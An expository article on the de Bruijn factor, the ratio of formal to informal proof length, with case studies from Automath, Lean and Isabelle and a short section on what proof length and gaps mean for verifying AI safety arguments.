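# The de Bruijn factor, and what the length and gaps of proofs mean for verifying AI safety arguments

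## What the de Bruijn factor measures

The de Bruijn factor is the size of a computer-checkable proof divided by the size of the human-written proof it translates. It is named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, who in 1967 began to develop Automath, an early language for writing mathematics that a computer could check. He thought the ratio stayed constant from the start of a book to its end. With a factor of 4, a page of ordinary mathematics becomes roughly four pages of code. People who formalise mathematics use the factor as a rough measure of how much work it takes to be certain of a proof. It also interests researchers who hope to prove that an AI system will stay within stated limits, since such proofs might be too long for anyone to write.

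### Informal and formal proofs

An informal proof is written for human readers in ordinary language and symbols, and it leaves out routine steps. A formal proof is written in a fixed formal language, and every step follows a stated rule, so a program can check it. A person could in theory check it by hand, as Hales (2026) points out in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, but there are so many steps that in practice a computer does it. Software for writing and checking formal proofs is called a proof assistant, and Lean is the one most popular among mathematicians.

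A small lemma (an auxiliary theorem) shows the difference. Call the real numbers V₀. Let V₁ consist of pairs of elements of V₀, V₂ of pairs of elements of V₁, and so on. Each Vₙ gets a map fₙ from Vₙ to itself. The map f₀ sends everything to 0, and each later map acts on a pair (v, w) by the rule

fₙ₊₁(v, w) = (fₙv + w, v − fₙw).

The lemma is that applying fₙ twice multiplies a vector v by n, so fₙfₙv = nv. Reid Barton, posting as rwbarton (2019), gave a two-word proof, "By induction". A reader who wants the details has to work them out. For n = 0 both sides are 0. Suppose the lemma holds for n, and apply fₙ₊₁ twice to (v, w). The left entry of the result is fₙ(fₙv + w) + v − fₙw = nv + fₙw + v − fₙw = (n + 1)v. Similarly, the right entry is (n + 1)w.

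In Lean, Barton, Commelin and colleagues (2019) state the lemma like this:

```
lemma f_squared : ∀ v : V n, (f n) (f n v) = (n : ℝ) • v
```

The symbol ∀ means "for every", and the dot multiplies a vector by a number. The `(n : ℝ)` makes Lean treat the whole number n as a real number, a distinction that no human reader needs. The proof takes five more lines. The command `induction n with n IH` splits the problem into the case 0 and the step from n to n + 1, and gives the name IH to the assumption that the lemma holds for n. For the case 0, `simpa only [nat.cast_zero, zero_smul]` uses the facts that the whole number 0 becomes the real number 0 and that 0 times any vector is the zero vector. For the step, `cases v` splits the vector into its two components, and `simp [f_succ_apply, IH, add_smul]` simplifies using the rule for fₙ₊₁, the assumption IH and a distributive law.

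Commands such as `induction` and `simp` are tactics, small programs that search for the steps of a proof so that a person doesn't have to type them. The distributive law and the facts about 0 come from a library, a collection of formalised definitions and theorems that new proofs can cite. Lean's library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems in 2.5 million lines of code, according to Hales. The kernel, another small program, checks each step the tactics produce. Lecture notes from MIT describe everything outside the kernel as "untrusted search". A fault in `simp` can make a good proof fail, but it cannot get a false lemma accepted if the kernel is sound.

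### The ratio and its two versions

The definition is a single division:

D = size of the formal text / size of the informal text

In his 2000 technical report *The De Bruijn Factor*, Wiedijk made this precise in two ways. His apparent factor compares the sizes of the raw files in bytes. His intrinsic factor compares their sizes after compression with gzip, a standard program that shortens files by removing repetition. Compression removes most of the differences in size that come from typing habits and notation. For example, indenting with tabs instead of spaces makes that part of the file eight times smaller but looks the same on screen. TeX, the typesetting language of most mathematical papers, uses 15 characters for the sign ⇔, while a proof assistant may need only 3.

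Wiedijk found that the two kinds of text compress about equally well, so that the apparent and intrinsic factors are approximately the same, but his own data support this only loosely. For four pages of a handbook of mathematical logic, which Bylinski and Rudnicki had translated for the proof assistant Mizar, he got an apparent factor of 6.7 and an intrinsic factor of 4.1. *A simplified framework for first-order languages and its formalization in Mizar* (2012) reports 5.4 and 3.3. In both cases the apparent factor, which uses the raw files, is more than 60 per cent higher than the intrinsic factor, which uses the compressed ones, so a reported figure means little unless one knows which factor it is.

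The factor is still usually calculated from compressed files. *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL* (Koutsoukou-Argyraki and Paulson, 2026) describes this as typical, though with the plain text of the paper instead of Wiedijk's TeX source, and gives 4 as a typical factor and 10 as not unusual. Wiedijk's later list of measurements, *The "de Bruijn factor"*, runs from 0.44 to 8.8, with most entries near 4. His explanation for the clustering is that people apparently choose texts whose difficulty suits their system. On his account, D depends on the system's power and on how much detail the original author gave, so a terser original would raise D even if the formal proof stayed the same.

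### One proof, measured several ways

The lemma about fₙ is from the proof of a 2019 theorem by Hao Huang. The theorem is about the hypercube of dimension n, whose corners are the strings of n bits, with an edge between any two corners that differ in exactly one bit. If you colour more than half of the corners, some coloured corner has at least √n coloured neighbours. In dimension 4, for example, colouring 9 of the 16 corners forces some coloured corner to have at least two coloured neighbours. Huang's theorem settled the sensitivity conjecture, a 30-year-old question about functions from bit strings to single bits. On 2 August, Commelin (2019) asked fellow Lean users in *sensitivity conjecture* whether they could formalise the theorem. Barton wrote a short LaTeX version the same day, a handful of people divided up the lemmas, and on 5 August they had a complete Lean proof, which took weeks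 more to tidy.

The measurement came the following spring. Buzzard (2020), in *de Bruijn factor of Lean?*, wanted a figure for an article, and Bryan Gin-ge Chen compressed the two files of the sensitivity proof to get one. The Lean file came to 5,931 bytes and the informal proof to 1,159, so

D = 5,931 / 1,159 ≈ 5.1.

Chen then stripped the Lean file of its comments, which are written for human readers and which the kernel ignores. This cut the compressed file by a third, to 3,960 bytes, and lowered D to 3.4.

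Counting lines gives different values again. Chen's informal file was very likely Barton's LaTeX note, which has 55 non-blank lines. A version of the Lean file close to the one Chen measured has about 370, or about 275 without comments.

| What one counts | Formal | Informal | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed bytes, with Lean comments | 5,931 | 1,159 | 5.1 |
| Compressed bytes, without Lean comments | 3,960 | 1,159 | 3.4 |
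| Non-blank lines, with Lean comments | about 370 | 55 | 6.7 |
| Non-blank lines, without Lean comments | about 275 | 55 | 5.0 |

Counting lines makes the formal proof look longer relative to the informal one, because a line of LaTeX often holds a whole sentence, while a line of Lean often holds one short command.

None of these figures includes the library. The Lean file imports its linear algebra from Mathlib, and some of that material was new. Commelin's collaborators had written general lemmas about dual bases and dimension for this proof, collected them in a separate file and then moved them into Mathlib. Each move made the project look shorter without reducing the total amount of formal mathematics. Mario Carneiro, who co-founded Mathlib, advised Buzzard not to count such material unless the informal text also contains it. That is a sensible rule for comparing like with like, but it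 can leave out most of the code. *FormaTheoria* (2026), a project that works towards formalising the classification of finite simple groups, lists one section whose single source page takes 5,654 lines of Lean, or 103,572 with its library code. The smaller number is the relevant one for a mathematician adding a theorem to a field that already has a library, but a field without one first needs an amount of code closer to the larger number.

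The de Bruijn factor also depends on what is stored as the formal text. A Lean or Isabelle file is a script of instructions from which tactics build the actual proof. The proof assistant Metamath stores the finished proof with every inference written out, and *Formalization of the prime number theorem and Dirichlet's theorem* (2016) estimates factors of 19.9 and 7.67 for the two theorems it checks that way. Pruning can also shorten a script considerably. Hales reports that it cut an AI-written proof about sphere packing in 24 dimensions from about 500,000 lines to about 200,000, which reduces D by more than half for the same theorem.

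### Gaps

A gap is a step that an informal proof does not spell out and that the reader must supply or take on trust. Barton's "By induction" is one. Another is his remark that a second map in the proof is injective (it never sends two different vectors to the same place). He gives no reason for this, and proving it takes seven lines in Lean. Gaps keep informal proofs readable, and most are harmless. *Capturing properties of planar diagrams in Lean proof assistant software* (2025) notes that simple proofs that rely on the reader become long and tedious in Lean, but also that the "obvious" steps papers omit can hide subtle mistakes for years or decades. Even expert referees cannot close some gaps.

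The amount of code needed to fill a gap has little to do with how hard the gap looks on paper. The induction for fₙ involves real algebra, but `simp` handles it in one line. Barton also states in one sentence that certain coefficients of fₙ have size 1 for neighbouring corners of the hypercube and 0 for all others. In Lean that sentence becomes an 18-line lemma that uses two lemmas about neighbours, of 15 and 22 lines. The total is 55 lines, as many as in his entire note. The group tried several definitions of "neighbour" to shorten this, until Patrick Massot concluded that there was "some kind of pain conservation law here". *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) found similar unevenness when AI agents did the translating. Algebraic arguments usually grew by a small factor, while arguments about spectra that needed new supporting lemmas could grow tenfold. A D of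 5 for a whole proof is therefore an average over parts that can expand by very different amounts.

### Safety arguments and three questions

A safety argument uses assumptions and evidence to support the claim that a system is acceptably safe. Suppose a company wants to show that its coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, cannot leak customer records. The company assumes that all traffic from the agent's machine passes through one gateway. Its evidence is the gateway's source code and a network scan that found no other route. It reasons that no record gets out, because all traffic passes through the gateway and the gateway blocks any message that contains a customer record. It concludes that the agent is safe enough to deploy.

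A proof assistant can check the inference. Whether that makes the agent safe depends on three questions, and each applies to a theorem in pure mathematics as well as to the gateway:

1. Do the steps follow?
2. Does the formal statement say what its authors meant?
3. Are the assumptions true of the world?

The kernel checks whether the steps of a proof follow, and the de Bruijn factor measures how much longer the proof becomes when it is written in a form the kernel can check.

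The question about meaning concerns the formal statement, which is the theorem as written in the formal language together with the definitions it uses. The sensitivity proof is a mild example. Its Lean file proves Huang's theorem about hypercubes, but not the further argument, due to Gotsman and Linial, needed to reach the sensitivity conjecture. A later project, *Sensitivity Theorem in Lean 4*, builds on the file and proves the bound for functions on bit strings. Both proofs are correct, but they prove different statements. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* reports a more serious case, in which AI agents produced valid Lean proofs of theorems weaker than the intended ones, sometimes by assuming what they should have derived. Comparing the formal and informal texts by eye is laborious. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (2026) counted 1,362 declarations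 (named definitions and lemmas) in one human-written formalisation of the eight-dimensional sphere-packing proof, against roughly a hundred theorems, formulae and definitions in the informal version. Only the definitions that the final theorem depends on can change its meaning, but somebody has to find and read them. At the gateway, somebody would have to read the definition of "contains a customer record" and check whether it covers a record that the agent has encrypted first.

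The question about the world hardly arises for Huang's theorem, since no physical hypercube has to match the one in the proof. For the coding agent, the answer depends on cables, settings and people. If an engineer has left a second network connection switched on, the kernel will still accept the proof, but the records can leave through that connection.

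## Landau's textbook in Automath

In 1968 de Bruijn's group in Eindhoven set out to translate a whole book into Automath. They chose Edmund Landau's *Grundlagen der Analysis* ("Foundations of Analysis", 1930), which starts from axioms for the natural numbers 1, 2, 3, … and builds up the fractions, real numbers and complex numbers in a long series of short theorems with unusually detailed proofs. L. S. van Benthem Jutting translated it for his doctorate and described the work in *Checking Landau's "Grundlagen" in the Automath System* (1979). He finished in September 1975, and the next month a Burroughs mainframe checked all 13,433 lines in two hours. The translation was the main test of de Bruijn's belief that a formal text grows in proportion to the informal one.

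### Reading Automath

An Automath text is a list of lines, each of which introduces a name. The name can stand for a variable or an assumption, as in "let y be a natural number". It can also stand for something the writer postulates without proof, such as an axiom. Paulson (2021), in *NG de Bruijn and AUTOMATH*, gives the example of REFL, the axiom that everything equals itself. Otherwise, the name abbreviates an expression made from earlier names.

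Every name has a type, written after a colon. For example, `y:nat` means that y is a natural number. De Bruijn treated proofs in the same way, so the line

`t3:=satz18(y,1):more(pl(y,1),y)`

means that t3 is a proof of y + 1 > y, which one gets by applying Satz 18 (Theorem 18) to the numbers y and 1. A theorem is a name for a proof, and to cite the theorem is to use the name. The computer works out what `satz18(y,1)` proves and compares it with the statement after the colon.

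*N.G. de Bruijn (1918–2012) and his Road to Automath* (Dechesne and Nederpelt, 2012) reports that the checking program was only a few pages long, while the translation was about 500 pages. The program had the same role as the kernel in a modern proof assistant. Despite its small size, it had two faults, which left some doubt about the result in 1975. Two of de Bruijn's colleagues wrote a new checker, and in April 1977 the whole book passed that one too.

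### Two sentences from Satz 27

Satz 27 states that every non-empty set of natural numbers has a smallest element. Landau calls the given set N and lets M be the set of numbers less than or equal to every element of N. He writes "1 gehört zu M nach Satz 24" (1 belongs to M by Theorem 24). In his next sentence he adds that not every x belongs to M, because if y is in N then y + 1 is not in M, "wegen y + 1 > y" (since y + 1 > y).

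In Automath these two sentences become eight named steps. In the table, `lb(n)` means that n is in M, and `con` means a contradiction.

| Step | What it proves | In ordinary notation | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | `lbprop(1,n)` | if n is in N, then 1 ≤ n | Satz 24 |
| t2 | `lb(1)` | 1 is in M | t1, for every n |
| t3 | `more(pl(y,1),y)` | y + 1 > y | Satz 18 |
| t4 | `not(lessis(pl(y,1),y))` | y + 1 ≤ y is false | t3 and Satz 10 |
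| t5 | `not(lbprop(pl(y,1),y))` | "if y is in N, then y + 1 ≤ y" is false | t4 and the assumption that y is in N |
| t6 | `not(lb(pl(y,1)))` | y + 1 is not in M | t5 |
| t7 | `con` | contradiction | t6 and the assumption that every number is in M |
| t8 | `con` | contradiction, with no particular y assumed | t7 and the fact that N is not empty |

Steps t1 and t2 translate Landau's first sentence, and t3 is his "wegen y + 1 > y". He leaves most of t4 to t8 to the reader. Van Benthem Jutting could not cite Satz 24 directly, because it states that x ≥ 1 and t1 needs 1 ≤ x. He had to prove the reversed version separately and cite that.

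Some of the length comes from the language. The proof of t5 reads `th4"l.imp"(<y>p,lessis(pl(y,1),y),yp,t4)`, where `yp` is the assumption that y is in N. The first two items in the brackets spell out the statements "y is in N" and "y + 1 ≤ y". The computer could have worked out the first from `yp` and the second from `t4`, which is a proof that it is false. A later extension of Automath lets the writer omit such items, but its checker came too late to be used for Landau's book.

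The proof of Satz 27 also shows how much D can depend on the choice of informal proof. Landau argues by contradiction twice. His proof has 139 words in German and took 36 lines of Automath, with 458 occurrences of names. Van Benthem Jutting then found a more direct proof that has 116 words in German and took 23 lines, with 264 occurrences. The German became 17 per cent shorter and the Automath, counted in names, 42 per cent shorter.

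### What Landau left out

Landau tells his readers that he assumes only logical thinking and a knowledge of German. The Automath version had to spell out the logic, which took 1,068 lines, about 8 per cent of the text. Van Benthem Jutting concluded that the logic behind mathematics is much easier to formalise than mathematics itself.

The rest of the extra length came from smaller omissions, none of which made a theorem false. Landau's definition of addition for real numbers distinguishes cases by the signs and sizes of the two numbers, and translating it took about 180 lines. In the proof of Satz 182 he leaves several cases to the reader. Van Benthem Jutting remarks that one cannot leave this task to "a non-human reader without further instructions". Landau also uses the fact that the sum and difference of two integers are integers without proving it. In his last theorem on the real numbers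 he picks a number that has to lie between two others but does not check that it does.

Other difficulties were about meaning, and the checker could not have found them. Landau introduces zero and the negative numbers with the words "Wir erschaffen" ("we create") and calls this a definition. Van Benthem Jutting doubted that it was one, since it brings new objects into existence as an axiom does. He first translated it as a set of axioms. He found it unsatisfactory to assume more than the axioms for the natural numbers, so he then wrote a second version of the chapter that constructs the real numbers from objects already defined. The computer accepted both versions. Satz 196, on the sign of a product, could be read as an implication in one direction or in both, and Landau's proof only cites a definition. Van Benthem Jutting proved both directions.

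In one place, Van Benthem Jutting could not follow Landau's book at all. After showing that the whole numbers among the fractions obey the same axioms as the natural numbers, Landau concludes that they have all the same properties and replaces the natural numbers with these copies from then on. A reader accepts this at once. In Automath, it would have meant proving the theorems of chapter 1 again for the copies, and then again after each later extension of the number system. Van Benthem Jutting proved a few of them again "as a matter of prestige", but never used these proofs and kept the original natural numbers to the end.

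### One book, three figures

De Bruijn (1980), in *A Survey of the Project Automath*, called the ratio the "loss factor", for what one loses in shortness. Based on this and other translations, he thought it might be as high as 10 or 20 but did not grow from one chapter to the next. He added that efficient abbreviations could reduce it without much difficulty.

Van Benthem Jutting had already counted the expressions the computer stored for the formal text, with every part of an expression counted as an expression too. For the informal text, he roughly estimated the number of German words, counting "x" and "+" as words. The last column of the table below is calculated from his line counts.

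| Chapter | Automath expressions | German words | Expressions per word | Automath lines per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Natural numbers | 12,200 | 3,200 | 3.8 | 28 |
| 2. Fractions | 25,800 | 4,900 | 5.3 | 33 |
| 3. Cuts (positive real numbers) | 30,300 | 5,300 | 5.7 | 41 |
| 4. Real numbers | 35,000 | 5,500 | 6.4 | 40 |
| 5. Complex numbers | 60,500 | 11,000 | 5.5 | 24 |

Wiedijk later compared file sizes. A TeX version of the book takes 189 kilobytes and the Automath version 736, an apparent factor of 3.9. After compression they take 42 and 155 kilobytes, an intrinsic factor of 3.7. He counted only one of the two versions of chapter 4. According to the manual of his own checker, *A Nice and Accurate Checker for the Mathematical Language Automath*, van Benthem Jutting had given him the formal text on floppy disks, with 534 bytes missing in 15 places. No working Automath checker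 survived, so Wiedijk wrote one to check that he had repaired the files correctly.

The estimates for this one book are 10 or 20, about 5.5, and just under 4. The last two differ mostly because one comes from counting words and expressions and the other from counting bytes. A German word takes a little over 6 bytes of TeX on average, because TeX spells out its symbols and formatting commands. An Automath expression takes only 4 or 5 bytes, partly because van Benthem Jutting had what he later called an excessive preference for short names. Counting bytes therefore makes the informal text longer relative to the formal text.

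De Bruijn's factor of 10 or 20 was a loose impression from many translations, and he didn't say what he was counting. Elsewhere in the survey he guesses that Landau's book, as coded inside the computer, might be 10 to 50 times as large as a direct encoding of Landau's words and symbols. The coded text, with both versions of chapter 4, took about 6,500 kilobytes, or 34 times the size of Wiedijk's TeX file, which fits that guess.

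The table supports only a weak form of the claim that the factor is constant. The number of expressions per word rises by two thirds over the first four chapters and then drops. Van Benthem Jutting attributed the high value in chapter 4 to the definitions by cases, and thought the low value in chapter 1 might be due to the absence of calculations. Five chapters are too few to rule out a slow upward drift, although the factor measured in lines is lowest in the last chapter. They are enough to rule out rapid growth, since a factor that doubled with each chapter would have reached about 61 in chapter 5.

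### Why the length need not explode

An explosion was a reasonable thing to fear, because later mathematics rests on earlier mathematics. Take a basic symbol d₀ and define

d₁ = d₀ + d₀, d₂ = d₁ + d₁, d₃ = d₂ + d₂,

and so on. Each definition uses the previous one twice. Replace every name by its definition and d₃ contains 8 copies of d₀, while dₙ contains 2ⁿ. For n = 42 that is about 4.4 trillion copies. If the names stay in place, the 42 definitions fit on a page, and a 43rd adds one more line. The same holds for lemmas. A proof that cites a lemma twice needs the lemma's name twice and its proof only once.

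Real mathematics contains chains like this. Bourbaki, a group of mostly French mathematicians who published under one name, defined the number 1 in terms of a few basic signs. According to the abstract of Adrian Mathias's *A term of length 4 523 659 424 929* (2002), they suggested that the definition, written out in full, would run to some tens of thousands of symbols. Solovay (1998) calculated the length by computer and sent Mathias the result, about 4.5 trillion, which is the number in the paper's title. Solovay also tried a variant with one extra layer of definition, in which ordered pairs, which Bourbaki took as basic, are defined in terms of sets. The length rose to about 2.4 × 10⁵⁴, more than 10⁴¹ times the original.

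A writer can leave defined names in place, but a checker could still run into trouble if it had to replace them all with their definitions. The Automath checker avoided this where it could. To decide whether a(p) equals a(q), it first tried to show that p equals q, and used the definition of a only if that failed. In the 1975 run it replaced a name by its definition 20,063 times, about one and a half times per line, and it found these steps without help. De Bruijn estimated that spelling out every application of the rules would make a text hundreds of times longer.

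The factor is not always modest. Harrison (1996), in *Feasibility*, described a counterexample, a variant of Gödel's sentence that asserts its own unprovability. For any computable limit on length, however large, one can construct a sentence φ that means "every formal proof of φ is longer than the limit". If φ were false, it would have a formal proof within the limit, and a sound system does not prove false sentences. So φ is true. It also has a formal proof, because a computer can in principle check every candidate within the limit and find that none proves φ. The informal argument takes four or five sentences, while every formal proof of φ in that system exceeds the limit, so no constant bounds D for all theorems.

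Harrison regarded such sentences as pathologies that would never arise in ordinary mathematics. He thought exponential growth in proof length would probably have doomed the formalisation of mathematics. But all the evidence he knew of, from the systems Automath, Mizar and HOL, suggested that the length of a formal proof is "a fairly modest linear function" of its length in a textbook. His case for linear growth is therefore empirical and depends on which texts people have tried to formalise.

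### Wiedijk's other texts

Wiedijk collected ten intrinsic factors, including the one for Landau. Isar, in the table, is the proof language of Isabelle.

| Informal text | Amount | System | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nathanson, additive number theory | 1 page | HOL | 0.44 |
| A proof about orderings of multisets | 1 page | Isar | 1.1 |
| The same proof | 1 page | HOL | 1.3 |
| Nakamura, Fuwa and Imura, image processing | 6 pages | Mizar | 3.1 |
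| Landau, foundations of analysis | whole book | Automath | 3.7 |
| Knopp, infinite series | 3 pages | HOL | 3.7 |
| Engelking, general topology | 1 page | HOL | 3.7 |
| Cohen, computability and logic | 4 pages | HOL | 4.1 |
| Gierz and colleagues, continuous lattices | 4 pages | Mizar | 4.1 |
| Whyburn, topological analysis | 1 page | HOL | 8.8 |

Six of the ten factors lie between 3.1 and 4.1, although the systems differ greatly in power. Mizar, for example, works at a higher level than Automath, but its 3.1 for the image-processing paper is not far below Automath's 3.7 for Landau. Wiedijk attributes this to the paper leaving out much more than Landau's book does. Several facts near the end of the paper, for instance, come with only the remark that they "are easily derived".

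Wiedijk thought that people choose texts that suit their system. If so, the cluster near 4 may mostly show how much extra writing people will accept, because someone who sees that a page would grow twentyfold will probably pick another. The cluster would then be poor evidence that mathematics in general has a factor of about 4.

De Bruijn's claim was about whether the factor grows within a single book, whatever its value. The choice of book does not bias a test of this claim, provided the translator covers the whole book, including the hard passages, as van Benthem Jutting did. The other nine measurements cover at most six pages each, which is too little to test the claim.

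The choice of Landau does introduce a selection effect. De Bruijn wrote that the group picked the book because its style is very constant and "the steps do not get bigger towards the end". Many authors leave more to the reader as a book goes on, which would make D rise even if Automath worked equally well on every chapter. The translation therefore supports the narrower claim that the factor stays roughly constant as long as the author's level of detail does. De Bruijn also found large differences between subjects. Proofs that several forms of the axiom of choice are equivalent hardly grew in Automath, while analysis and combinatorics were hard because mathematicians in those fields rely on experience they are barely conscious of using. Later formalisations of research papers have reached factors of about 10, and in the proofs about the seL4 operating system kernel, length has grown faster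 than linearly.

### The de Bruijn threshold

In his 2000 report, Wiedijk also found it plausible that people would start using proof assistants for serious work, such as checking their own results and communicating the precise details to others, once the assistants brought the factor below a certain value. He called this value the de Bruijn threshold and expected it to vary with the kind of mathematics. He hoped the threshold would not be less than 1, since he thought a formal proof could probably never be as short as the informal one. He later added to his list a page of number theory with a factor of 0.44, which shows that a formal proof can sometimes be shorter.

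Automath's history is hard to reconcile with a threshold. De Bruijn hoped that mathematicians would have a proof checker on their desks within one or two decades. They did not adopt Automath, although its factor of 3.7 was as low as most later systems' factors. In 2012 Dechesne and Nederpelt still thought the average mathematician had very little willingness to accept a computer's help with proofs. Many mathematicians have since adopted Lean, although its factor for Huang's theorem was between 3.4 and 5.1, hardly an improvement on Automath's.

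The comparison is unfair to Lean, because Barton's note leaves far more to the reader than Landau's book does, and the Lean formalisation had to supply the missing detail. A fair test would have every system translate the same texts. Wiedijk imagined such a benchmark, with texts in various styles, but thought the technology of 2000 was not ready for it. Without one, a threshold for D is hard to locate. Dechesne and Nederpelt expected mathematicians to accept formalisation for a different reason, once there was a large enough library of formalised mathematics they could use.

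## Research papers formalised in Isabelle

Landau spelled out almost everything, which helped to keep the factor for his textbook near 4. Research papers are written for specialists and leave out much more. Koutsoukou-Argyraki, Li and Paulson (2021), in *Irrationality and Transcendence Criteria for Infinite Series in Isabelle/HOL*, formalised results from three ordinary journal papers to see how much longer the proofs become. The results give conditions under which an infinite sum of fractions is irrational (not a ratio of two whole numbers) or transcendental (not a solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients). The formal text came to about 1,960 lines for a 1974 paper by Erdős and Straus (an estimated factor of 25), 1,054 for a 2002 paper by Hančl (21) and 990 for a 2005 paper by Hančl and Rucki (13).

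These factors are ratios of line counts. Wiedijk recommends comparing compressed sizes in bytes instead, but Koutsoukou-Argyraki and her co-authors thought such precision "of questionable value" because mathematical texts differ so much in density.

### An inequality that Erdős and Straus did not write down

One of the 1974 theorems is about prime numbers. Let pₙ be the nth prime, and let a₁, a₂, a₃, … be positive whole numbers that never decrease. Suppose that pₙ/aₙ² tends to 0 and that aₙ/pₙ comes arbitrarily close to 0. Then the sum

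p₁/a₁ + p₂/(a₁a₂) + p₃/(a₁a₂a₃) + …

is irrational. With aₙ = n, for example, the theorem covers 2/1! + 3/2! + 5/3! + 7/4! + …

Erdős and Straus (1974), in *On the Irrationality of Certain Series*, prove this by contradiction in about a page. If the sum were rational, there would be a positive whole number B and integers cₙ with Bpₙ = cₙaₙ − cₙ₊₁ for all large n. Near the end they need the cₙ to be small, and they simply write that cₙ < √n/4 for all large n. To justify this, the Isabelle proof needs the inequality

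8B ln n + 1 < √n/4 for all large n,

which is nowhere in their paper. A mathematician accepts it on sight, because square roots outgrow logarithms. (They take their time about it. Even for B = 1, the inequality fails until n reaches about 150,000.)

The first Isabelle proof of this inequality took 19 lines, which go through the following steps:

1. ln n/√n tends to 0, by a lemma in the library.
2. So 8B ln n/√n also tends to 0, because 8B is a constant.
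3. 1/√n tends to 0.
4. So the sum 8B ln n/√n + 1/√n tends to 0.
5. By the definition of a limit, this sum is less than 1/4 for all large n.
6. Multiplying by √n, which is positive once n > 0, gives the inequality.

Almost every step has to cite a lemma by name, even the step that n is eventually greater than 0, which uses `eventually_gt_at_top`.

Manuel Eberl had just written a tactic called `real_asymp` for problems of this kind. It expands a function into a series of terms, each negligible compared with the one before, and uses the series to determine how the function behaves as n grows. The tactic reduced the 19 lines to one.

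The tactic cannot handle the nth prime, so steps about primes stayed long. Erdős and Straus remark that their sum "satisfies the hypotheses" of an earlier theorem. Checking this requires the fact that pₙ₊₁/pₙ tends to 1, and proving that took 28 lines even with the prime number theorem (pₙ is roughly n ln n) already in the library. A bound on the distance between the Nth and the 2Nth prime, which they state without proof, took 56 lines. The Isabelle file, Koutsoukou-Argyraki and Li's *Irrational_Series_Erdos_Straus*, also contains a proof of about 90 lines that the series in the main theorem converges, which the 1974 paper never discusses. These three gaps account for only about 170 of the 1,960 lines, so most of the length must come from elsewhere, much of it from smaller omissions of the same kind.

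Sometimes formalising shortened an argument. Erdős and Straus construct the first terms of the sequence cₙ and then write "Proceeding in this manner we get the desired sequence". The Isabelle version defines the whole sequence by a two-line recursion and proves the required properties by induction. This made one part of the original argument unnecessary, and the formalisers left their translation of that part in the file as a comment.

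### One repaired proof and one theorem taken on trust

The formalisation revealed small errors, none of which made a theorem false. A few inequalities in the 1974 paper needed correcting. Hančl and Rucki had claimed that for every number A > 1, the terms of their sum eventually shrink by more than a factor of A at each step. This fails for A = 3 if every second step only halves the term, which their hypotheses allow. When Koutsoukou-Argyraki and colleagues wrote to them, Hančl and Rucki replied that the proof needs this only for some A > 1, and the proof worked with that change.

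The formalisation left a larger gap where the two transcendence theorems depend on a result that Klaus Roth proved in 1955, about how closely fractions can approximate certain irrational numbers. As far as the formalisers knew, nobody had formalised Roth's long proof, so they explicitly assumed his theorem. Isabelle has therefore checked that Hančl and Rucki's theorems follow from Roth's, and the factor of 13 covers only that part. The formalisers say mathematicians make such assumptions anyway, but recommend doing so only for fundamental results that many people have checked.

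### Other theorems measured in Isabelle

Džamonja, Koutsoukou-Argyraki and Paulson (2021), in *Formalising Ordinal Partition Relations Using Isabelle/HOL*, report a de Bruijn factor of roughly 23 for a theorem about colouring pairs of elements of an infinite ordered set. Jean Larson's proof takes seven pages and the formal version some 4,600 lines, not counting two earlier theorems it depends on. The expansion was very uneven, with an 11-line proof becoming 150 lines and the nine-line last paragraph of another becoming about 600. That paragraph includes the remark that two sequences, each already cut into pieces, fit a certain alternating pattern. Justifying this requires joining neighbouring pieces until the pieces of the two sequences alternate in increasing order. The formalisers thought it would be unreasonable to ask Larson for this justification, but it took them weeks to produce. They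 first wrote a function that joined the pieces of one sequence at a time, but could not show that the result was in the right order, so they replaced it with a definition that treats both sequences together.

Paulson (2021), in *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle*, formalises both theorems from an unusually careful exposition by Świerczkowski. He compares 12,400 lines of Isabelle with 30 pages of 35 lines each, which gives a factor of 12. For the core of the first theorem, after all the preliminaries, he compares 671 lines with 80 and gets 8.4.

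Edmonds, Koutsoukou-Argyraki and Paulson worked mainly from lecture notes in *Formalising Szemerédi's Regularity Lemma and Roth's Theorem on Arithmetic Progressions in Isabelle/HOL* (2022). The regularity lemma says that one can divide the vertices of any large graph into a limited number of parts so that the edges between most pairs of parts look random. Roth's theorem on arithmetic progressions, which is unrelated to his 1955 result, says that any sufficiently dense set of whole numbers contains three that are evenly spaced. A "rough calculation" gave a de Bruijn factor of about 4 for both.

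The lowest factor comes from the 2026 paper by Koutsoukou-Argyraki and Paulson on the union-closed conjecture. The conjecture is that if a finite family of sets contains the union of any two of its members, some element lies in at least half of the sets. Aaronson, Ellis and Leader had proved in one page that, for a special kind of family, the sets contain on average at least half of all the elements. The conjecture follows for these families by a counting argument, which they left out. That argument took 53 of the 240 lines in Isabelle, and the compressed Isabelle file was still slightly smaller than the compressed paper. This comparison somewhat understates the factor, because the paper's file also contains a literature review and a bibliography.

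| Result | Informal source | Isabelle lines | Reported D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős and Straus's criteria | research paper | 1,960 | 25 |
| Ordinal partition theorem | research paper, 7 pages | 4,600 | 23 |
| Hančl's criteria | research paper | 1,054 | 21 |
| Hančl and Rucki's criteria | research paper | 990 | 13 |
| Gödel's incompleteness theorems | detailed exposition, 30 pages | 12,400 | 12 |
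| Szemerédi's regularity lemma | lecture notes, 6 pages | 1,000 | 4 |
| Roth's theorem on progressions | lecture notes, 6 pages | 1,500 | 4 |
| Union-closed special case | research paper, 1-page proof | 240 | below 1 |

The last column mixes counting methods. If a page were counted as 30 lines, as it was for the ordinal theorem, the regularity lemma would have a factor of 5.6 and Roth's theorem 8.3. The main union-closed theorem, without the added counting argument, takes 100 lines of Isabelle for its one page, a factor of about 3. The order of the table stays the same, but the range from top to bottom shrinks from more than 25-fold to about 8-fold.

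### Why the factors differ

Missing library material is the easiest cause to identify. The union-closed proof is about sums of sets, and Koutsoukou-Argyraki and Paulson had already built a library for those. When work on Hančl's paper began in early 2018, Isabelle had very little on infinite products, so the formalisers wrote a library for them, which became part of the next release. The formal proof of Hančl's main theorem is about 50 lines long, but about 800 lines of auxiliary lemmas come before it. Few such lemmas would usually exist already for a safety argument about an AI system, so the low factors are a poor guide to its length.

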